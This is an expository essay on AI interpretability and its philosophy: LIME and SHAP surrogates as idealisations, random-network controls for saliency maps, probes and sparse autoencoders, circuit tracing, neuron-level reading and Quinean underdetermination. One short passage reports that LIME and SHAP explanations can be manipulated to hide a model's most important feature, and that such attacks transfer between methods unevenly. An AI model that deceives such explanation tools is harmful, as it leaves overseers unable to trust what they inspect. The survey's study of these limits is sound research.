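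A black box with one input can show what people can learn from such a surrogate. Suppose the black box computes f(x) = x², and someone explains its output at x = 3 using the line 6x − 9, which touches the curve there. The line is off by (x − 3)², which is at most 0.01 between 2.9 and 3.1. But at x = 0, the line gives −9 while the black box gives 0.

| x | Black box, x² | Line, 6x − 9 | A different black box, 12x − x² − 18 |
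|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 |
| 2.9 | 8.41 | 8.4 | 8.39 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.6 | 9.59 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 2 |

The line justifies claims about small changes, such as that raising x from 3 to 3.1 raises the output by about 0.6, but not claims about large ones. It fits the black box in the last column just as well near 3, but if x goes from 6 to 10, that box's output falls from 18 to 2, while the original's rises from 36 to 100. A person who has only the line cannot tell which black box they are dealing with. The line also does not show *how* the black box computes its output. The box might get 9 by multiplying 3 by 3 or by adding 1, 3 and 5, and even a surrogate that was right for every input would not show which.

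LIME users also have to choose how far from the original input to take samples. If the samples are evenly spaced between a and b and weighted equally, the line that best fits x² has a slope of a + b. Samples from 2.9 to 3.1 therefore give a slope of 6, while samples from 0 to 10 give a slope of 10. Both slopes are correct, but the first describes the effect of a small change near 3, while the second describes the general trend between 0 and 10.

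When several inputs produce a result, it can be unclear how much each contributed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) borrows an example about someone who takes a creature with six legs and four wings to be a bee. They would accept that it was a spider only if it had eight legs *and* no wings. Their belief depends on legs and wings together, so there is no obvious way to give each a separate weight.

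### The charge that explanations are rationalisations

Rudin objected that a surrogate must be wrong in some cases. In 2021 Babic and colleagues, writing about health care, called explanations of this kind "fool's gold" that leaves people with "ersatz understanding". In their view, such explanations are mere rationalisations, which may have nothing to do with the actual reasons for a prediction. Fleisher sets out what he considers the best version of this objection:

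1. The surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
2. Its outputs sometimes differ from those of the black box.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but argues that people can still learn from them. The ideal gas law and the bat model have the same faults, and people learn a great deal from both.

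According to Fleisher, LIME's surrogates also have three marks of a good idealisation. They are simple enough for people to follow. They show which factors don't matter by setting their weights to zero, as the ideal gas law does with attraction between molecules. They leave out some real causes so that people can see the ones they care about. For example, an applicant usually wants to know what a modest rise in income would do rather than what each unit in the network does.

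Fleisher's best example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the network was relying on snow in the background, which was common in its training photographs of wolves. The developers could then predict that the network would fail on other sets of photographs. LIME's linear model works nothing like a neural network, but the developers learned something true and useful from it.

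The comparison with the ideal gas law is weaker when it comes to recognizing simplifications. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so they can see that the law deliberately sets this attraction to zero. A loan applicant who sees a weight of zero on race may take it literally. The zero may also be meant to deceive them, since Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people could get LIME and a similar method, SHAP, to produce explanations that hid the most important feature.

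Fleisher concludes only that nothing in principle prevents these methods from giving people understanding. He concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same decision, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He would judge which explanations to trust by the standards scientists apply to any model, such as how well it predicts. He points out that people know about the evolution of bats only through imperfect models. But researchers have much fuller access to a network, so they can reasonably demand more of an explanation of it.

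### Understanding as the goal

Páez would make understanding the goal, rather than explanation in the traditional sense. One reason is that he thinks nobody can give a true causal explanation of an opaque network's decisions, whereas people can gain understanding from models that are partly false. Another is that people differ in what they know. Doctors and parole officers can't be expected to become computer scientists, so researchers have to test which surrogate models these users can follow. Páez also wants to know what leads people to trust a model. Accurate predictions and a clear explanation may not be enough, because trust also depends on what people stand to lose if the model is wrong.

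Researchers can change an activation and observe the effect, so Páez goes too far in saying that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. Researchers can easily find true statements about a network, but they rarely have a true account short enough to understand, which is still a good reason to accept simplifications.

Páez also sets a higher standard for understanding than Fleisher does. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet knows why it is warming, but doesn't understand why unless they can say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Answering such questions requires some grasp of the whole system. Páez therefore doubts that people can learn enough by changing inputs and watching outputs, as LIME does, and prefers surrogates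 that represent the whole model. These have to cover far more cases than local surrogates, so they are usually either more complicated or less accurate.

### Whether users know the limits

Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare explanations of AI to scientific models, but they mean the comparison as a warning. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics because they know roughly where it stops being accurate enough. GPS satellites, for example, need corrections from general relativity. People who receive an explanation of a network need to know where the explanation is reliable, where it breaks down and where its accuracy is uncertain. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that researchers generally avoided testing this. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) reports that most surrogates in use still lack rigorous assurances.

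Sullivan explains that physicists can work out the limits of the ideal gas law from a more detailed theory of molecules, rather than purely by trial and error. They can derive a series of corrections to the law and show that these are tiny in the right conditions. People can also calculate the error of the line 6x − 9 exactly, because they know the formula for the black box. For a large trained network, people generally have to find a surrogate's errors by testing, and they cannot test every input. An input made up of 20 features, each on or off, has about a million possible values, and one made up of 100 has more than 10³⁰.

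A badly chosen idealisation can do harm. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing power, the modellers assumed nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. They later dropped this simplification because it put too much blame on farms.

Sullivan answers the critics by proposing to test idealisations. On the account Sullivan applies to LIME, a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. One possible test is whether the surrogate gives the same output as the black box for every input. Another is to remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box still decides the same way. If snow explains why a network answered "wolf", greying out the animal should not change the answer.

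Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP often fail by these standards. In one comparison, even the best method matched the black box in only about 85% of cases. Explanations can also change greatly when the input changes slightly, which suggests that they do not reliably identify what matters.

Sullivan suggests using several explanation methods together, as chemists use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions. This could make deception harder, since attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But people would need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once can confuse them. Sullivan therefore thinks this approach may suit only engineers checking a model.

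*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) applies van Fraassen's constructive empiricism to theories of black boxes. On this view, a theory must fit what people can observe and be useful in practice, but it need not be literally true. The problem of limits remains, because a theory that meets these standards may still fail on the next input.

### Understanding the network and understanding the world

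A scientist may care less about how a network works than about the phenomenon it predicts, such as a disease. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that "link uncertainty", rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a network's help. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Even a fully transparent model can have this problem. Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This showed how segregation *could* arise from individual preferences, without institutional racism. Although every move was visible, nobody could tell from the board whether such preferences had actually segregated any city. Years later, researchers found limited evidence that they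 had.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong. Another, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical conditions. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link is weaker.

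The last network predicted people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay in 91% of cases, and which of two women in 83%. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with these hormones. Despite its accuracy, it therefore gives people little understanding of why sexual orientation differs.

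Opacity cannot explain the difference between these cases, but knowing something about how a network works still helps people judge the link. Knowing what the network was responding to helped critics object to the developers' conclusion. Sullivan accepts that people need some high-level knowledge of this kind and would understand little if they knew only the inputs and outputs. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan adds that people need more transparency and stronger outside evidence when mistakes would be more serious.

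Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate network might not explain the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that scientists check a network's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither check shows whether the network reaches its predictions in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Suppose a network always predicts rain correctly from a barometer reading. An explanation that mentions only the reading would be faithful to the network, but it would not explain the rain, because the barometer does not cause it. Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world if scientists have other evidence to support them, but cannot establish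 how the world works.

People who want to change a decision need to understand both the model and the world. A bank might tell an applicant that its model would have approved the loan if their salary had been higher. If the applicant then moves to a better-paid job, the model may refuse them again because they have only just started there. The explanation was right about the model but was poor advice, because it ignored the connection between salary and time in a job. Sullivan makes this point in *SIDEs* and suggests that explanations meant as advice need to account for such connections.

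### When a network represents anything

Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine-learning models used in science are like highly idealised toy models. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, replies that scientists generally don't use them this way. In Schelling's toy model, coins on a board stand for people and empty squares for vacant houses, so researchers can reason from what happens to the coins to what might happen in a city. But when scientists train a standard network with few assumptions about their subject, they read off its predictions without deciding what its parameters stand for.

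Some philosophers say that a model represents something only if people can map its parts onto parts of the world. Kieval thinks that standard networks represent nothing on this view. Others say that a model represents something if scientists are justified in using it to draw conclusions about that thing. Networks might meet this condition, but only if making predictions is enough. A knee that reliably aches before rain would then represent the weather, and Kieval worries that such a standard would make representation trivial.

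To solve this, Kieval looks at how people design networks. The designers of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, built in a rule about the distances between amino acids. If one amino acid is 4 units from a second, and the second is 5 units from a third, the first and third can be at most 9 units apart. Kieval argues that when designers build in knowledge of their subject, they have some reason to think that the network has learned real structure, even if they cannot say what each part of the network represents. This rule holds for any three points in space, so it is weak evidence that the network has learned anything specific to proteins. Rules drawn from chemistry would be better evidence.

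These doubts are about whether networks represent the world, not whether surrogates represent networks. People build a LIME surrogate to stand for a particular black box, and they know which input each of its weights refers to. When researchers build a surrogate from a network's activations, it is harder to say what the surrogate's parts refer to.

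## Do interpretability tools show the model or their own workings?

The parts of a surrogate may correspond to something in the network, or they may only reflect how researchers built the surrogate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect good explanations to match what the network computes, while Morreale and colleagues deny that the network contains a finished explanation to match. Researchers can test a particular tool without settling this dispute, much as Hacking's microscopists identified artifacts without a correct theory of the microscope. One test is to run the tool on a network with random parameters, which has no learned mechanism to find, exactly as they would on a trained network. If the results look just as good, such results are not evidence that a trained network has learned anything.

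### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and drew new saliency maps at each stage. Some methods passed because their maps changed as the network lost what it had learned. The maps from two others, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised. They still showed a neat outline of the animal in the image, although the network could no longer recognise it.

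Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without having been trained to recognize animals. The two could look very similar. An outline of a bird seems to explain the answer "bird" largely because viewers expect a good network to respond to the bird. This supports the critics' warning that people can mistake such images for a direct view of the model. But researchers discovered the problem by experiment, and some other methods passed the same test.

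### A dead salmon and a random language model

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the software tested each one separately. If noise alone passes the test 5% of the time, about 500 out of 10,000 cubes will pass. Statisticians already knew how to correct for this, but researchers often left the correction out.

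*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, which is harder to fix. For example, researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict some property of a text from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. A probe's success does not establish that the network has identified the reviewer's opinion. In one experiment, probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters.

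The probes on the random copies were detecting a real signal. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same sentence the same way every time, and traces of individual words survive. A probe can therefore learn that one pattern of activations tends to go with "terrible" and another with "superb". The correction that the salmon study needed would not remove this result, because the probes beat guessing by a wide margin. Comparing them with guessing is a mistake when the question is what the network has learned.

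Some findings hold up when trained layers are compared with random layers rather than with guessing. Probes can partly predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produces in Pythia 160M, a small language model. The model's input word vectors already account for about 45% of the variation in location. When researchers passed these vectors through random layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better, and by the last layer the gap was far too large to be chance. So the later layers had learned something about geography, but anyone who compared them only with guessing would have credited them with information that was mostly present in the input vectors.

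### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list of features

Researchers who use a probe have to decide in advance what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives them a list of candidates. Sparse autoencoders grew out of work in the 1990s on how the brain encodes images. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

It became popular because single neurons (a common name for a network's units) seemed impossible to read. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model called Inception v1, responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores its features as overlapping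 patterns across many neurons. Researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder would separate these patterns, in five steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large collection of texts and record the activations at one place in it. Each token gives a list of numbers, h.
2. An encoder converts h into a much longer list, z, with one entry for each candidate feature. It multiplies h by a set of weights, adds constants and applies a function that sets most of the entries to zero and leaves none negative.
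3. A decoder has a fixed pattern of activations for each candidate. It multiplies each pattern by that candidate's entry in z and adds up the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise |h − ĥ|² + αR(z). The first term is the error in the reconstruction. R(z) is a penalty for using many candidates or large entries, and α sets how much the penalty counts.
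5. For each candidate, researchers collect the passages in which its entry is highest. A person or a language model reads them and writes a label, such as "mentions of Paris".

Candidates are assigned meanings only in the last step. Before that, training rewards candidates that reconstruct the activations efficiently, whether or not the model uses those candidates.

Suppose researchers record only two activations, and for some token these are 1.2 and 1.6. An autoencoder with the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild them perfectly as 1.2A + 1.6B or as 2C. If R(z) is the sum of the entries of z, the penalty is 2.8α for the first and 2α for the second, so training favours the second and the researchers report one feature, C. If the designer had allowed only the patterns A and B, the researchers would have reported two features from the same activations. If the designer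 had also allowed only one pattern to be active at a time, they would have reported only B, with the 1.2 left over as an error.

The designer therefore chooses where to record, which texts to use, how many candidates to allow and how to keep most of them inactive. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways to do the last of these, including keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries and learning a separate threshold for each candidate.

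### Features in a network that has learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the labels reflect what a model has learned by using sparse autoencoders on models that have learned nothing. The models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers made versions of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random parameters. In some versions, each set of weights kept its original average and spread.

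A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers showed the language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked which passages had the marks in the right places for that feature. Among the larger networks, labels for random networks often scored about as well as labels for trained ones, so a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

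As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never gave the same input twice. The labels then scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring did not pass just any label. An autoencoder thus needs some regularity to work with, and in a random network that regularity comes from the text. If a feature in such a network is active whenever the word "Paris" appears, the label "mentions of Paris" correctly describes its activations, but it is not evidence of learning. Such a feature would also fail Harding's second test, because a random network performs no task for researchers to disrupt.

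Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. A feature that responds only to "bank" scores zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3 bits. In trained models the average score rose in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers deal with more abstract properties. In random networks it generally stayed lower and did not rise in this way.

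Their results also do not hold for every model. In the smallest Pythia model, labels for the random versions scored relatively badly. Anthropic had found a clear difference between trained and random networks in 2023, using a one-layer model, and other researchers found one in models trained on chess games. Heap and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may well find learned features in large language models, but they object to using the average label score as proof.

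### Training the same autoencoder twice

Researchers can also keep the model and texts the same and change only the random numbers from which an autoencoder's training starts. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using two autoencoders, each with 32,768 candidates, trained on activations from Pythia 160M. They matched the candidates in pairs and counted a pair as the same feature if the two patterns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Only 42% of the features had a match. For autoencoders with 131,000 candidates trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. Even when they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, on average about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

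The designer's choices also affected the overlap. It fell when the designer allowed more candidates or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. An older version of the method, which uses a penalty, gave more consistent features than a newer one, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries.

A feature that does not reappear may still correspond to something in the activations. One of the autoencoders had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The label predicted well when the feature would activate, yet the other autoencoder had nothing similar. Perhaps the activations contain more patterns than either autoencoder can represent, and the random start influences which ones each learns.

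Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for another explanation. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the space of possible activations.

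For example, suppose one run finds three features along the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds them along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.67, so by the 0.7 rule the runs have no features in common. But adding and subtracting multiples of the directions in either set can produce any pattern of three activations. The region these directions span is a property of the model's activations, but the choice of directions within it depends on the run.

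Removing the stable features made the model's predictions much worse, whereas removing four times as many unstable ones had little effect. About 39% of the labels for unstable features mentioned fragments of words, against 11% for stable ones. These results are a good reason to rely more on stable features, but they do not replace the test on random networks, because a feature that only tracks a word in the text might also be stable.

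### A readable network in place of the original

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons do at each layer, using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. They then substitute these features for the neurons to get a *replacement model*, which should be easier to understand. It chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases.

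That is far better than chance, since the model chooses among many thousands of tokens, but Rudin's objection to surrogates applies. The replacement is often wrong, and even when it is right it may reach the answer differently. The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study. At each layer they add an error term, the difference between what the original neurons produced and what the features produced. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

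This exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error term makes up for whatever they miss. Suppose the neurons in one layer add 10 to the score for the answer "Austin". If the features account for 7, the error term supplies the other 3. If the features accounted for none, the error term would supply all 10 and the output would still match. Error terms have no labels, so whatever passes through them is unexplained. Copying the attention patterns also doesn't explain why the model attended to those tokens.

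Interventions on the original model are better evidence. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their diagram showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When they swapped the activity of the Texas features for that of California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be surprising if the Texas features existed only in the replacement model.

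Anthropic's companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimates that circuit tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they saw only part of the mechanism. The study presents mainly successes, as is usual when demonstrating a new method. These cases show that circuit tracing sometimes finds real steps in a computation, but not how reliable a new diagram is likely to be.

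### Reading neurons directly

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most of a model's own neurons are readable. If this is right, researchers don't need a second network to interpret the model. The paper marked a change of mind for Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find one of the standard examples of superposition. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

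Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. On this account, many neurons look muddled because they branch out during training. For example, a neuron for the letter pair "iy" later came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Even the famous neuron for cats and cars may have one function. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. Researchers could check this by showing the network V shapes with no cat or car.

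Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits through neurons without training a replacement. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's paper, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

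However, comparison with random text is an easy test. The label "mentions of the Titanic" would do well even if the neuron responded to every kind of ship. Two other results are stronger evidence for the descriptions. Models given the descriptions could write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Replacing a neuron's real activations with predicted ones could also undo much of the damage caused by switching it off.

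In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". Whether the neuron has one job or two depends on whether we count what it responds to or what it contributes.

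The case for neurons is also disputed. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000. The largest needed only 21.5%, but it has many more neurons, so this came to about 286,000. Nobody could follow that many at once, even if every neuron had a clear label.

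Some of the apparent order may also come from how models sort their input. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Neurons in an expert can seem very selective because the router has already selected the tokens that reach them. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router depends much less on which token it receives.

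*Media Monitor* also gives two broader criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure does not contradict Cammarata's, because someone could know what 90% of the neurons respond to and still understand very little of how they work together.

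### Whether reading neurons removes a layer of mediation

Reading neurons directly removes one layer of mediation. A neuron is part of the model, so everyone who downloads the parameter file has the same neurons. Researchers don't have to choose the number of candidates, train an autoencoder from a random start or add error terms. They might still be wrong to treat the neuron as the natural unit. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

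But researchers still have to choose texts, decide how weak an activation can be and still count, and write a label for the neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it seems to have one subject or several depends on how weak an activation people count. A tool also wrongly judged some of this neuron's activations to be unrelated to the ship, because it looked only at the preceding text and the neuron was often signalling that the word "boat" came next. The automatic description of when the "John" neuron is active does not mention John.

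Sparse autoencoder features have these problems too, because they also need texts, thresholds and labels. Shone and Dunlap do add one new instrument, the J-lens, to see what a neuron contributes. It estimates how activations inside a model affect the words the model is likely to produce, and researchers calculate it by averaging over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these positions add a lot of noise, and they describe an improved version that mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor results. This version also filters out spurious words, which requires someone to decide which words are spurious.

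Neurons have the advantage of staying the same when researchers change how they label them. If two labels for a neuron conflict, researchers can try other texts, another threshold or another lens to find out which caused the conflict. When labels from two autoencoders conflict, the features themselves may be different, so it is harder to tell what the conflict is about.

### Controls that separate artifacts from findings

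Each control changes one thing and shows whether the finding depends on it. None of them catches every kind of mistake.

| Control | Sign of an artifact | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tool on a network with random parameters | The results are just as good | A trained network may use information that a random one merely passes on |
| Replace the input with noise, or shuffle the labels a probe has to predict | The results are just as good | The finding may reflect the text and not the model |
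| Retrain the tool from another random start | The finding disappears | Every run may share the same false assumption |
| Change the activations in the original model | The behaviour does not change as predicted | Another part of the model may compensate |
| Predict activations on new texts | The predictions fail | The new texts may be too easy or too similar to the old ones |

Researchers can also keep the input vectors and randomise only the later layers, as in the experiment on places, to learn what those layers add. A partly trained copy of the model can show whether a feature appeared early or late in training.

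*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, like a figure from an opinion poll. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure mistakes. An explanation's error is the average difference, over all the questions, between its answers and the network's true answers. Researchers can only sample some of the questions and texts, so they should also report how much the explanation changes with a different sample.

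They can then compare the result with random networks. If they run the same method on B random networks and n of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (n + 1)/(B + 1), the probability of a result at least this good if the trained network were no different from the random ones. If none of 20 random networks does as well, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If two out of 100 do, it is 3/101, or about 0.03. Such tests need not take much computation, because some alternatives to full randomisation, such as randomly rotating the activations of one layer, need only one run of the model.

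Under this proposal, the critics of transparency are partly right. People choose the questions and the form of the explanation, and they can make choices that favour the explanation they already like, as long as they report them. But once they have made those choices, how well an explanation does depends on the network, and a researcher who dislikes the result cannot change it by looking at the network differently. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to produce.

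## Is there one correct account of how a model works?

Researchers who report every explanation that passes their tests may find that some of the explanations conflict. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine described a similar problem, in which a linguist is staying with people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of the language says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit", but it could also mean the rabbit's ears, its whiskers or an animal that is running.

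The linguist can test these guesses by waiting for a rabbit that is sitting still or has its ears hidden. Quine was more interested in guesses that nobody can test this way, such as "undetached part of a rabbit". Whenever someone points at a rabbit, they also point at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "is the same as". If the linguist translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the guess about parts still fits the answers. Quine concluded that two complete translations could fit everything the speakers ever say or do and still conflict, and that there would be no fact about which was right.

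When accounts of a network conflict, researchers may only need a better test, as the linguist does with the ears. Or they may face the problem that interested Quine, where no test would help because there is no fact about which account is correct.

### Learning without rules

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, uses Quine to argue that people can interpret neural networks but never fully explain them. Demichelis takes an explanation to be an account with no ambiguity, like a mathematical proof, and an interpretation to be a partial account that depends on who needs it and why.

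Demichelis takes a further argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If someone points to a pencil and says "this is tove", the word might mean "pencil", "wood", "round", "hard" or "one". People learn which it is by using the word with others. Wittgenstein thought no set of rules captures this use, because each rule would need another rule to interpret it, and so on without end. Demichelis thinks training a network is similar. Engineers show it labelled pictures of cats because they can't write down rules for recognising a cat, so it makes no sense to ask afterwards which rule the network follows. Demichelis still wants people to interpret networks as well as they can, because some networks discriminate against groups who already suffer injustice.

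This sets a very high standard for explanations. Few accounts of anything outside mathematics are free of ambiguity, yet doctors can explain why a patient has a fever. Demichelis also compares "gavagai" to the network that labelled photographs "wolf" when they contained snow. But that case is more like the rabbit's ears, because people found out what the network was responding to by covering parts of the photographs.

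A network has a rule even if nobody wrote it, because its parameters determine its answer to every possible picture. It is less clear whether people can find a rule much shorter than the parameters, and whether they would find only one.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether there is only one correct account of how a model works. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics. A method makes explanations identifiable if only one explanation can pass its tests. To find out whether interpretability methods meet this standard, they trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test each one.

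Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Two explanations conflict if they are meant to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but differ in the algorithm or the place. The researchers tested two strategies for finding explanations.

Researchers who look for the circuit first remove parts of the network and check whether what remains still gives the same outputs. They measure this by the circuit error:

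circuit error = 1 − (1/n) Σ m(x)

Here n is the number of inputs, and m(x) is 1 if the circuit and the full network give the same output for input x and 0 otherwise. A circuit that agrees with the network on 97 of 100 inputs has an error of 0.03. The researchers then interpret the circuit by assigning each neuron a logical operation, such as "both inputs are on". To do this, they choose a threshold and count activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0.

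Researchers who start with the algorithm write down a candidate and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. Suppose the candidate has a step that works out whether both inputs are on. The researchers run the network with both inputs on and record the activation of the neuron they suspect. Then they run it with only one input on, but paste in the recorded activation. If someone makes the same swap in the algorithm, its answer changes from 1 to 0. If the network's answer also becomes 0, the two match for this pair of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of all pairs for which they match:

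IIA = (1/n²) Σ m(b, s)

Here b is the input the network runs on, s is the input the researchers copy the activation from, and m(b, s) is 1 if the algorithm and the network give the same answer after the swap. If each input consists of two values that can be on or off, n is 4, so there are 16 pairs. An IIA of 1 means that every swap has the predicted effect.

Méloux and colleagues began with exclusive or (XOR), the function that the nine-number network computes, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Their networks had two layers of three neurons between the inputs and the output. They report full counts for two of these networks:

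| | One XOR network | Another XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with no error | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms with an IIA of 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ways of matching those algorithms to neurons | 159 | 12 |

Each circuit in the network on the left had about 536 interpretations on average. Neither strategy therefore led to a single explanation.

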